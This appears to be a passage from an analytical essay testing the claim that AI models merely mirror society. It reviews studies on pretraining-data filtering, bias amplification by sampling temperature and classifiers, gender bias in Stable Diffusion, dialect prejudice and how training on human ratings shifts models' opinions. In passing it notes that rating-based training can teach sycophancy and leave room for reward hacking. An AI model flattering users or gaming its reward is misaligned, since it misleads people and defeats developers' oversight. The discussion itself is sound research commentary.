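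So the claim that developers don't select what a model reflects is false for any model built this way. A developer could still say it didn't know what its filters were removing. That excuse was reasonable for C4's creators in 2019, but it has been weaker since Dodge and colleagues published their results.

The makers of newer models often disclose less than C4's creators did. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer, and that the reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and several others didn't mention filtering for harmful content. By contrast, *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model, lists the model's data sources and explains where the developers did and did not filter for consent, personal data and toxicity.

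### What filtering can remove, and at what cost

Developers can filter specialized knowledge out of training data with fairly little computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed, and a small classifier examined the rest. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips.

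The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of related but harmless knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had received safeguards only after pretraining.

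The method has limits. The strictest filter removed every document with enough suspicious terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining set, and many of those documents were probably harmless. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt. The models were also small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights. Even so, a developer that lets a model learn this material can't easily claim that filtering it out was too expensive.

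Results for image generators are less encouraging. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on sets of pictures that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, such as violence and nudity. They then gave every version the same 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to provoke unsafe pictures. When 9.6 percent of the training images were unsafe, 26.4 percent of the generated images were unsafe. That share fell to 20.6 percent with 1.2 percent unsafe training images, and was still 16.6 percent with none. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

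Mislabeled training pictures could not explain the remaining 16.6 percent. When the researchers removed every picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, 13.6 percent of the results were still unsafe. They suspect that the generator can combine harmless elements into something harmful. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the results were unsafe no matter what the training set contained. This supports the user version of the defense, since almost all the unsafe pictures came from prompts meant to produce them. The no-choice premise still fails, because filtering prevented some of those pictures.

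Stereotypes are harder to filter than either of these. The distortion that Guilbeault and colleagues found is in the proportions of the pictures, so a filter that checks them one at a time would miss it. A photograph of a 28-year-old woman who is a doctor, for example, has nothing wrong with it. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticized companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering. A developer could instead give more weight to pictures of older women, but it would first need to notice the imbalance and decide which proportions are right.

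### Reasons to keep toxic text

Defenders can reply, correctly, that nobody can read billions of pages and that automatic filters make crude mistakes, as the C4 blocklist did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses, but it still argues for filtering because the safeguards developers add later are unreliable. But developers also choose crude filters. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove only a small amount of harmful content.

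Toxic text can be useful training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering it out made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognizing it, which would be a drawback for content moderation. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text on purpose. They trained small language models on C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models got better at detecting toxicity.

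The researchers then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. They used a prompt asking for respectful answers, and they tried two forms of post-training, one on sample answers and the other on people's preferences between answers. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns linked to toxicity while it writes. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

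| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Li and colleagues think this is because training on more examples of toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so it is easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. Strong steering still made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data. The models had only about a billion weights, so the best proportion for a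 commercial model could be quite different.

These results seem to conflict with those of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters remove different kinds of content. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and only a few documents contain them. Rudeness requires no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any source, and examples of it may help the model learn what to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

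The reply gives developers a good reason to keep some toxic text, but keeping it is still a choice. That choice also makes the later stages of training more important. In the table, a developer that kept the 4chan text but skipped the treatment would have had the most toxic model.

### Rewriting the data

Developers can also add text to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behavior more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Elon Musk proposed a much larger change in June 2025. Frustrated with some of Grok's answers, he announced a plan to have a new version of Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data", Axios reported. According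 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, he also asked users of his social network X for "divisive facts" to use in training, which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

The complaint about political balance has some basis. OpenAI used Reddit votes to select pages for GPT-2, and in the 2016 figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 43 percent of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. But Musk's remedy would give more influence to people who answer his posts, who aren't a representative sample either.

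A year later, the web was still the primary source of Grok's training data, according to xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which describes the collection as "intentionally broad". Whatever became of the rewriting plan, Musk had treated the training text as something his company could correct. When Grok praised Hitler the month after he announced the plan, Musk blamed its compliance with users. That may well have been part of the cause, but given the plan, he could not plausibly claim that xAI had no say in what Grok learned.

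## How training and sampling exaggerate patterns in the data

Once a developer has chosen the training data, the fidelity premise depends on whether a pattern appears as often in the model's output as in those data. Researchers have compared the two frequencies since at least 2017. Their results depend on the kind of system they tested and, more than one might expect, on which data they compared it with.

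### Output, data and society

Bias amplification is the model's rate minus the data's rate, counted as positive when the model moves further in the direction the data already lean. For pictures of men and women in some job, a common formula is

amplification = |*M* − 50| − |*D* − 50|

where *M* is the percentage of men in the model's output and *D* is the percentage in its training data. If men make up 70 percent of the training pictures and 84 percent of the output, the amplification is 34 − 20 = 14 percentage points. The vertical bars, which turn negative numbers positive, make the formula work for jobs that lean female too. A negative result means that the model has weakened the skew.

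Many studies compare the output with society instead of the training data. If *S* is the percentage of men among the people who actually do the job, then

*M* − *S* = (*M* − *D*) + (*D* − *S*)

Suppose that *S* is 60. The output then exceeds the real share by 24 points. The pictures already contained 10 of those points, and training and sampling added the other 14. A comparison with labor statistics gives only the 24-point total. That total refutes the claim that the output matches the workforce, but only the 14 points count against the claim that the system passed on its data unchanged.

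### A setting that exaggerates

A model can learn its data perfectly and still produce exaggerated output. Suppose 70 percent of the people pictured doing a job are men, and a language model trained on the captions has learned this proportion exactly. When it describes someone in that job, it gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.3. The software around the model then uses these probabilities to choose a word.

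If the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities, 70 percent of the descriptions will be of men. If it always takes the likeliest word, all of them will be. Most systems allow something in between through a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software replaces each probability *p* with

*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (the sum of all the options' probabilities, each raised to the power 1/*T*)

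At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49 and squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so the new probability of "man" is 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or about 84 percent.

| Temperature | Share of men in the output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| Close to 0 | 100% |

Developers have good reasons to lower the temperature, since it makes answers more consistent and rules out many odd word choices. But the setting acts only on probability, so it makes mentions of a minority group rarer along with the odd words. Here the source premise holds and the training was flawless, yet the fidelity premise fails at every temperature below 1. The no-choice premise also looks weak, because whoever runs the model can change the temperature without retraining it.

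Real sentences are more complicated than this example because a model spreads its probabilities over thousands of words, and one early choice, such as a first name, can determine the gender used in the rest of the text. Image generators use a different sampling procedure, but many have a comparable setting that reduces variety to match the prompt more closely.

### Cooking, ovens and keyboards

The early measurements came from systems that label photographs. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied one that names the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were 33 percent of the cooks in the training pictures, but only 16 percent of the cooks the trained system identified in new pictures with a similar mix. The share of men fell from 40 to 12 percent for "serving" and rose from 88 to 100 percent for "tuning".

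Across the 212 activities, the average amplification was smaller than in those cases, at 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Amplification tended to be larger in more lopsided activities, averaging 7.2 points where one gender had more than 70 percent of the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues wrote a correction that keeps the predicted gender ratio for each activity close to the ratio in its training pictures. It reduced the average amplification by about 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

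*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identified three faults in this measure. It looked only at the majority group in each category, so it could miss changes affecting other groups. It also ignored the proportions of men and women in the whole collection. In the 2017 study's second set of photographs, men appeared in 56 percent of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as a male object. But men made up about 71 percent of everyone in the collection, so ovens were actually linked to women. The trained system strengthened that link, but the measure recorded a 10-point reduction in bias.

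The third fault was that the measure could not show the direction of influence. Men appeared in 70 percent of the training pictures with keyboards and in 83 percent of the system's labels for such pictures. A man in the picture could have made the system more likely to report a keyboard, or a keyboard could have made it more likely to report a man. The second explanation turned out to be correct. In pictures of men, the system reported keyboards less often than it should have.

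Wang and Russakovsky therefore replaced the single measure with two. For women and painting, the two differences are

- group to task: P(model reports painting | woman) − P(painting | woman)
- task to group: P(model reports a woman | painting) − P(woman | painting)

where P(*x* | *y*) is the share of the pictures with *y* that also have *x*. To get an overall score in either direction, they average the differences over all groups and tasks, reversing the sign wherever a group and a task occur together less often than chance would predict. In their example, 30 of 40 women are painting and 10 of 40 men are. Suppose that a system reports painting for 36 of the women and 4 of the men. The difference is +0.15 for women and −0.15 for men. Reversing the sign for men gives an average of 0.15, so the system has amplified the bias by 15 points.

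When a user asks an image generator for "a nurse", the model supplies the gender, so the relevant direction is from task to group.

The older finding still appeared under the new measure, but much of the exaggeration came from leaving the cutoff for reporting "man" at its default. The photograph system reported men in 75.6 percent of cases, when the true figure was 71.2 percent. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cutoff until the totals matched, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 correction, which was much more complex, had reduced it only to 0.021.

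They also showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to amplify or weaken a skew, so defenders and critics could each accurately cite a result from the same test. They had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, and scored the same answers against three baselines. Compared with equal use of "he" and "she", the task-to-group amplification was 0.137. Compared with pronoun counts in Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, it was 0.037. Compared with American labor statistics, it was −0.125, so by that baseline the model weakened the existing skew.

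### Why accurate guessing exaggerates

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) explains mathematically one reason that a system trained to fit its data can exaggerate the patterns in them. Suppose a program must label photographs as showing a man or a woman, 75 in 100 show men, and the photographs are too blurred to reveal anything. The program does best by always answering "man", which is right in 75 percent of cases. If it instead answered "man" at random three quarters of the time, it would match the data's proportions but be right in only 62.5 percent of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rewarding accuracy therefore leads the program to label every photograph "man", although only 75 percent show men.

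Most photographs do contain some evidence. Let *p* be the majority's share, and suppose that the program relies on a measurement that follows a bell curve in each group, with the two averages *d* standard deviations apart. The most accurate program chooses the majority unless the evidence against it is strong enough to outweigh the majority's head start, which is *L* = log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). It then gives the majority label to this share of cases:

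1 − (1 − *p*) Φ(*d*/2 − *L*/*d*) − *p* Φ(−*d*/2 − *L*/*d*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The program relies more on the stereotype when the groups are harder to tell apart. With *p* at 0.75, it labels 79 percent of cases as the majority when the groups are 2 standard deviations apart, 89 percent when they are 1 apart, and 99 percent when they are half a standard deviation apart.

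Leino and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In a dataset on drug use whose two classes were hard to tell apart, the larger class made up 78 percent of the cases but about 90 percent of the predictions. In a breast cancer dataset with well-separated classes, the larger class was overpredicted by only 2 percentage points. They proved that, under their assumptions, removing this kind of amplification makes predictions less accurate, which gives developers an excuse for leaving it in, at least where accuracy matters more than proportions. Developers don't have that excuse for a second kind the researchers identified, in which a program trained on too little data gives too much weight to many weak clues, because removing those clues reduced the bias without hurting accuracy.

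The argument applies to programs that must choose one label. It doesn't apply to the standard pretraining penalty for a language model, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the data. But software that always picks the most likely word also chooses only one option, so it exaggerates patterns in the same way as the photograph labeler.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested when exaggeration occurs, using groups that carry no social meaning. They sorted small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into two arbitrary classes, then inverted the colors of some, like photographic negatives. The inverted and normal pictures were the two groups, so they could set the bias exactly, for instance by inverting 20 percent of one class and 80 percent of the other.

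The trained systems amplified the bias at nearly every level between none and total. No prejudice was involved, so training alone can exaggerate a pattern. The amount varied with choices that developers make:

- **Model size.** Amplification was lowest at a middling capacity. Hall and colleagues think that a small model falls back on the easiest clue, here the inverted colors, while a large one can use that clue to become more confident.
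- **Amount of data.** Amplification was lower with very small and very large training sets. With few examples, the model may not have learned the bias at all.
- **Length of training.** Amplification was strongest early on, then fell as the model learned to recognize the objects themselves, though it rose slightly near the end.

Amplification also depended on whether the group or the class was easier to recognize. When the researchers swapped the two, so that the model had to report the inversion and the objects formed the groups, early training *weakened* the bias. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification appeared mainly when the group picture was more visible. Gender is often easier to see in a photograph than occupation, so this finding may explain the cooking results. However, Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers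 with two groups and two classes, and they warn that language models may behave differently.

Researchers define amplification in different ways. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines it by comparing error rates. If models trained separately on two groups have errors of 4 and 6, a gap of 2, and a single model trained on both has errors of 3 and 8, a gap of 5, then the shared model amplifies the disparity by a factor of 2.5. The paper finds that stopping training early can reduce this amplification, whereas Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training. The two results are compatible because a model can have a small gap in errors between groups and still overstate a stereotype.

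### What remained of the exaggeration in Stable Diffusion

The best evidence for the fidelity premise comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public set of captioned pictures from the web. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled 500 training pictures for each of 62 occupations, using pictures whose captions named the job. For each occupation, they also generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used software to judge the gender of each face.

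At first, the generator seemed to exaggerate patterns in its training data by an average of 12.57 percentage points. For engineers, women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures but only 10 percent of the generated ones.

The researchers then found that about 60 percent of the captions stated a gender, and that people were more likely to state it when it was unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics and 30 percent of the pictures of male mechanics. Because people often write "female mechanic" for a woman but only "mechanic" for a man, the captions with no gender words go mostly with pictures of men. The test prompts had no gender words either. Among engineers, women appeared in 40 percent of the pictures whose captions gave a gender and in 10 percent of the rest, which is exactly the share the generator had produced.

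Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts. In one version they dropped captions with gender words, in another they kept only the 500 captions per job that were most similar to each prompt, and in a third they did both. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Prompts | Training pictures compared | Average amplification (points) |
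|---|---|---|
| Four short prompts | All captions naming the job | 12.57 |
| Four short prompts | Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Four short prompts | Most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Four short prompts | Most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

About two thirds of the original figure came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. The remaining 4.35 points varied with the wording of the prompt. The figure was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the job, which could be due to chance, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", which is too large to be chance. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that subtler mismatches explain part of the remainder.

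The lowest figure, 0.68, makes the generator look somewhat less biased than it is. When a caption specified gender, as in "female mechanic," the generator drew that gender 98 percent of the time. The 2.05 for captions without gender words is therefore a better measure. Both figures are small but statistically above zero. The data are also incomplete, because Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a component called CLIP, whose training data are not public and may be the source of part of the bias.

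This result supports the defense, because most of what looked like distortion was the generator reproducing a habit of the people who wrote the captions. It also shows how easily a critic can compare a model with the wrong part of its data. But the result helps the developer less than it might seem to, because people rarely type prompts that read like web captions. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten, although one in four engineers pictured in the collection is a woman. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that rewriting the captions to resemble real prompts might reduce the gap, which is a change the developer could make.

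### Exaggeration compared with people

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that AI is "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They say studies typically find larger effects in models than in either the training data or the people who produced those data, and they cite five studies. The evidence for the comparison with people is much better than the evidence for the comparison with training data.

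*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in ten occupations with American labor statistics. A classifier judged 99 percent of the generated software developers to be white, while 56 percent of real ones are. Every generated flight attendant appeared to be a woman, although women are only a modest majority in that job. This is strong evidence that the generator exaggerates demographic imbalances in the workforce. The comparison doesn't show how much of the exaggeration was already in the training pictures, and Seshadri's team later found that much of the apparent gender amplification in Stable Diffusion can come from the captions.

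*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides another example. The researchers showed 12 language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and recorded which adjectives the models linked to the writer. No text mentioned race. For most of the models, the top five adjectives for the African American English texts included "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Compared with surveys from 1933 to 2012 in which Americans chose adjectives for African Americans, the models' associations agreed best with the 1933 answers and were more negative than those in any survey. When the researchers asked the models about African Americans openly, the adjectives were much kinder, and for most models more positive than in any of the surveys.

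This comparison is with people rather than training data, and it is slightly uneven because the surveys asked people openly about a racial group, while the models' most damaging results came from an indirect test. Respondents in 2012 may have held views they would not tell a researcher, so the gap between models and people could be smaller than it looks. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models reflect what people now say.

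A third study, by Lehr, Banaji and others, reported that GPT-4o shifts its attitudes much as people do when they want to seem consistent with their own choices. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reply in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that text already in a conversation shapes what a model writes next, and that explaining the result doesn't require anything like a human self. The two papers disagree about what causes the effect, and neither explanation relies on measuring the training data.

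Marin-Llobet and colleagues have good grounds for saying that models can exaggerate human prejudice, but their claim about training data needs evidence from studies like Seshadri's, which are rare because companies seldom publish the data. The commentators know this and propose, among other things, that companies disclose their data sources and give independent auditors access to models from each stage of training.

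*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) compared people with two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama, using four inkblots and eight abstract artworks that have no established meaning. First, 300 people said what the pictures brought to mind. Then, for each pair of groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts, 300 other people predicted what members of each group would say. The models did the same tasks.

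The researchers measured stereotyping by having a model guess which group each set of answers belonged to. A score of 50 percent means the groups' answers look alike. The table gives the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Topic | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 49.3% | 65.0% | 90.4% |
| Gender | 53.8% | 74.8% | 84.9% |
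| Personality | 60.0% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| City or country | 50.8% | 74.9% | 95.4% |
| Morning or night person | 51.9% | 78.2% | 97.0% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in an inkblot. People expected some difference, and the model predicted a far larger one. The survey had even encouraged people to expect a difference by falsely telling them that research had found differences between the groups. The researchers call the models' pattern "stereotype hallucination" because its content did not match the small actual differences.

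The study compares many individuals with one model that answered the same question repeatedly, and a single model naturally varies less. Some of the answers came from temperatures as low as 0.3, which reduces variety further, although the models' answers were less varied than people's even at a temperature of 1. In a follow-up, GPT-4o mini received each participant's answers to three pictures and had to predict the answer to the fourth. Its predictions were still too uniform, but this test did not ask about groups, so it shows a loss of variety rather than stereotyping. A defender could reply that the stereotypes are familiar from the training text and were applied to new pictures. That would support the source premise for the stereotypes but not for the supposed difference in what the groups see.

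The wording of a task can change the size of a bias even when the model and its data stay the same. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) used an existing set of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version that annotators wrote to preserve its intent. Three models rated the tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions generally got better scores. When they rated the two versions together, the gap usually widened. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference in scores divided by how much the differences vary) rose by about 52 percent. Other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

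"Amplifies" in that title means that the bias was larger than in separate ratings, not that it was larger than in the data or in people. People may also draw sharper contrasts when they judge two things together, but the team did not test this. The result is still a problem for the fidelity premise, because the same model passed on different amounts of prejudice depending on the format of the question. A company that builds a hiring tool chooses whether the tool scores applicants one at a time or ranks them against each other.

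### When output becomes training data

Small exaggerations can grow if models learn from text that other models wrote. In the earlier example, 70 percent of the people pictured in a job are men. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds that a description is of a man, which raises the share to 84 percent. If a second model learns those descriptions perfectly and someone samples from it at the same temperature, the odds are squared again and the share rises to 97 percent.

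*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests something similar with a real but very small language model of half a billion weights. One copy of the model was trained further on text by people and another on text the model had generated. On a test with pairs of sentences, the first copy favored the sentence with the gender stereotype in 57.8 percent of pairs and the second in 61.3 percent, where 50 would mean no preference. A separate measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65. The changes are modest, the model is small, and developers who use generated text usually filter it. Still, a developer that trains on such text can hardly attribute the added skew to society.

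Later training can increase bias as well. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks an open model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training stages. The model showed bias in 17.8 percent of the test after pretraining, about twice that after training on sample answers, and still more after later stages.

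## How training on human ratings changes what a model says

Post-training pushes a model toward answers that score well. Someone decides what scores well, so anyone who defends an assistant as a reflection of society has to explain how those scores came to reflect society.

### From a rating to an answer

To train a reward model, a developer usually collects tens or hundreds of thousands of choices in which a rater has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, for turning the scores of two answers into a prediction about the rater:

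P(rater prefers A) = exp(*r*(A)) ÷ (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores, and exp(*x*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1.1 for A gives 75 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a higher probability to the choices the raters made. If they prefer one answer to another three times in four, the gap moves toward 1.1. So far the mirror comparison works fairly well, except that the reward model reflects the raters' preferences rather than society's.

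The mirror defense works less well once the developer trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in theory, this training multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(*β* × *r*), where *r* is the answer's score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The developer sets *β*, which controls how far the assistant may move from its starting point to get a higher score.

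Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother. To use invented numbers, the pretrained model would advise against the loan 20 percent of the time, but raters prefer that advice 75 percent of the time.

| *β* | Share of answers advising against the loan |
|---|---|
| 0 (ratings ignored) | 20% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 6 | 99% |

The assistant matches the raters' 75 percent only if *β* is about 2.3. At higher values, it almost always gives the advice the raters favored, even though a quarter of their choices went against it. A low temperature exaggerates preferences in a similar way, but this exaggeration is in the model's weights.

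The formula also gives the defense some support. It multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Ratings would then only select among patterns the model had already learned. But real training only approximates the formula, and the reward model has to score many answers that no rater saw, which makes reward hacking possible.

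Developers choose the raters and write the instructions that tell them whether to prefer, for example, a blunt answer to a tactful one. Some developers instead have a language model rate answers by written rules, which replaces the raters' taste with the developer's. If raters like hearing that they are right, the assistant may learn sycophancy. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tests whether the choice of raters matters by training models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The effects were limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, training on women's ratings of toxicity did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

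### Opinions before and after

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to poll questions with those of the American public. The models are long obsolete, but the study is still useful because some had only been pretrained and others had also learned from human feedback. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each option in 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

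For each question, the score for agreement is

1 − *d* ÷ (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of options and *d* is how far, on average, one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce the group's. Suppose that a group splits evenly between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" on a four-option scale, while the model always picks "a great deal". Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, so *d* is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83. The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models.

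| Group | davinci (pretrained only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model, davinci, was about equally close to conservatives and liberals, and closer to poorer people than to richer ones. The later model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and closer to richer people than to poorer ones, but it was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals.

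One reason is that text-davinci-003 had almost stopped varying its answers. On most questions it gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option, and it approved of President Biden more than 99 percent of the time. No large group of Americans is that united. Santurkar and colleagues used a temperature adjustment to exaggerate each group's most popular answers, and found that on contentious topics the model's answers came close to the exaggerated ones for liberals and moderates. They describe the result as almost a caricature. The formula predicts roughly the same result when *β* is large.

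The model leaned toward the views of people like the raters OpenAI described in its paper on InstructGPT, a related model. They were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this does not prove the raters caused the leanings, because OpenAI did not publish who rated answers for its commercial products. Age is weak evidence of the raters' influence, since all nine models matched older people poorly, including those never trained on ratings. Training text from the web probably explains some of that mismatch.

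The comparison is also weak because OpenAI changed the pretraining between davinci and text-davinci-003, as well as adding training on human ratings. And AI21's feedback-trained model gave opinions much like those of its pretrained models, so this kind of training does not always move a model toward liberal views. How far the model moves, and in which direction, depends on how a company does the training.

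### What reward models favor

Elle examined seven open reward models rather than assistants. For each poll question, Elle had each model score every answer and converted the scores into probabilities. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall. In a second collection of opinions, gathered from people who had talked with chatbots, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Yet the ranking of groups by agreement was similar across models, and the best-matched people were Americans from the South with less formal education.

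That result is nearly the opposite of text-davinci-003's and closer to those of the pretrained models in the earlier study. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so one possible explanation is that it keeps opinions from pretraining that the ratings did not affect. Most of Elle's data date from 2024, and the reward models in commercial products may be quite different.

Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the reader has to say who planted the bomb. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". On this test, two of the reward models tended to score stereotyped answers highest, while two others tended to favor "unknown", sometimes even when the text gave the answer. A reward model that had done well on this test consistently preferred stereotyped sentences on another. Telling the models to answer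 as a member of a particular group barely changed their opinions. A developer who downloads a reward model because of its high score on a general benchmark could therefore import a prejudice without noticing.

To study where such preferences come from, Christian and colleagues gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in the vocabulary as a possible answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already differed in the same direction. When the team trained its own pairs of reward models on identical ratings, the gap shrank early on and then levelled off. Closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that was not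 enough with a third base model, Qwen.

This partly supports the source premise, because patterns from pretraining survive training on human ratings. But a shared society doesn't easily explain why Google's models favor love and Meta's favor freedom. The difference has to come from something the companies did, such as how they selected their data. A smaller firm also makes a choice when it picks one of these models to build on.

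Ratings may not be the most influential part of post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and finds that training on sample answers generally sets a model's values, and that later training on preferences rarely changes them. It also finds that different training methods can produce different values from the same preferences. These findings do little to support the no-choice premise, because developers also choose the sample answers and the training method.

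### Kind words and harsh judgments

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, found that models associate African American English with insulting adjectives. It compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. (This GPT-3.5 was again text-davinci-003, so the same caution about other differences applies.) The researchers scored the adjectives each model favored using crowd workers' ratings, which ran from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

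| Adjectives associated with | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open answers became much more flattering. The small change in the judgments based on dialect could easily be due to chance.

Those judgments also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues gave the models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standard American English. In first-degree murder cases where the sentence was either life or death, they chose death for 27.7 percent of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8 percent of the others. No court decides cases this way, but the models also matched speakers of the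 dialect with less prestigious jobs, and employers do use such systems to screen applicants.

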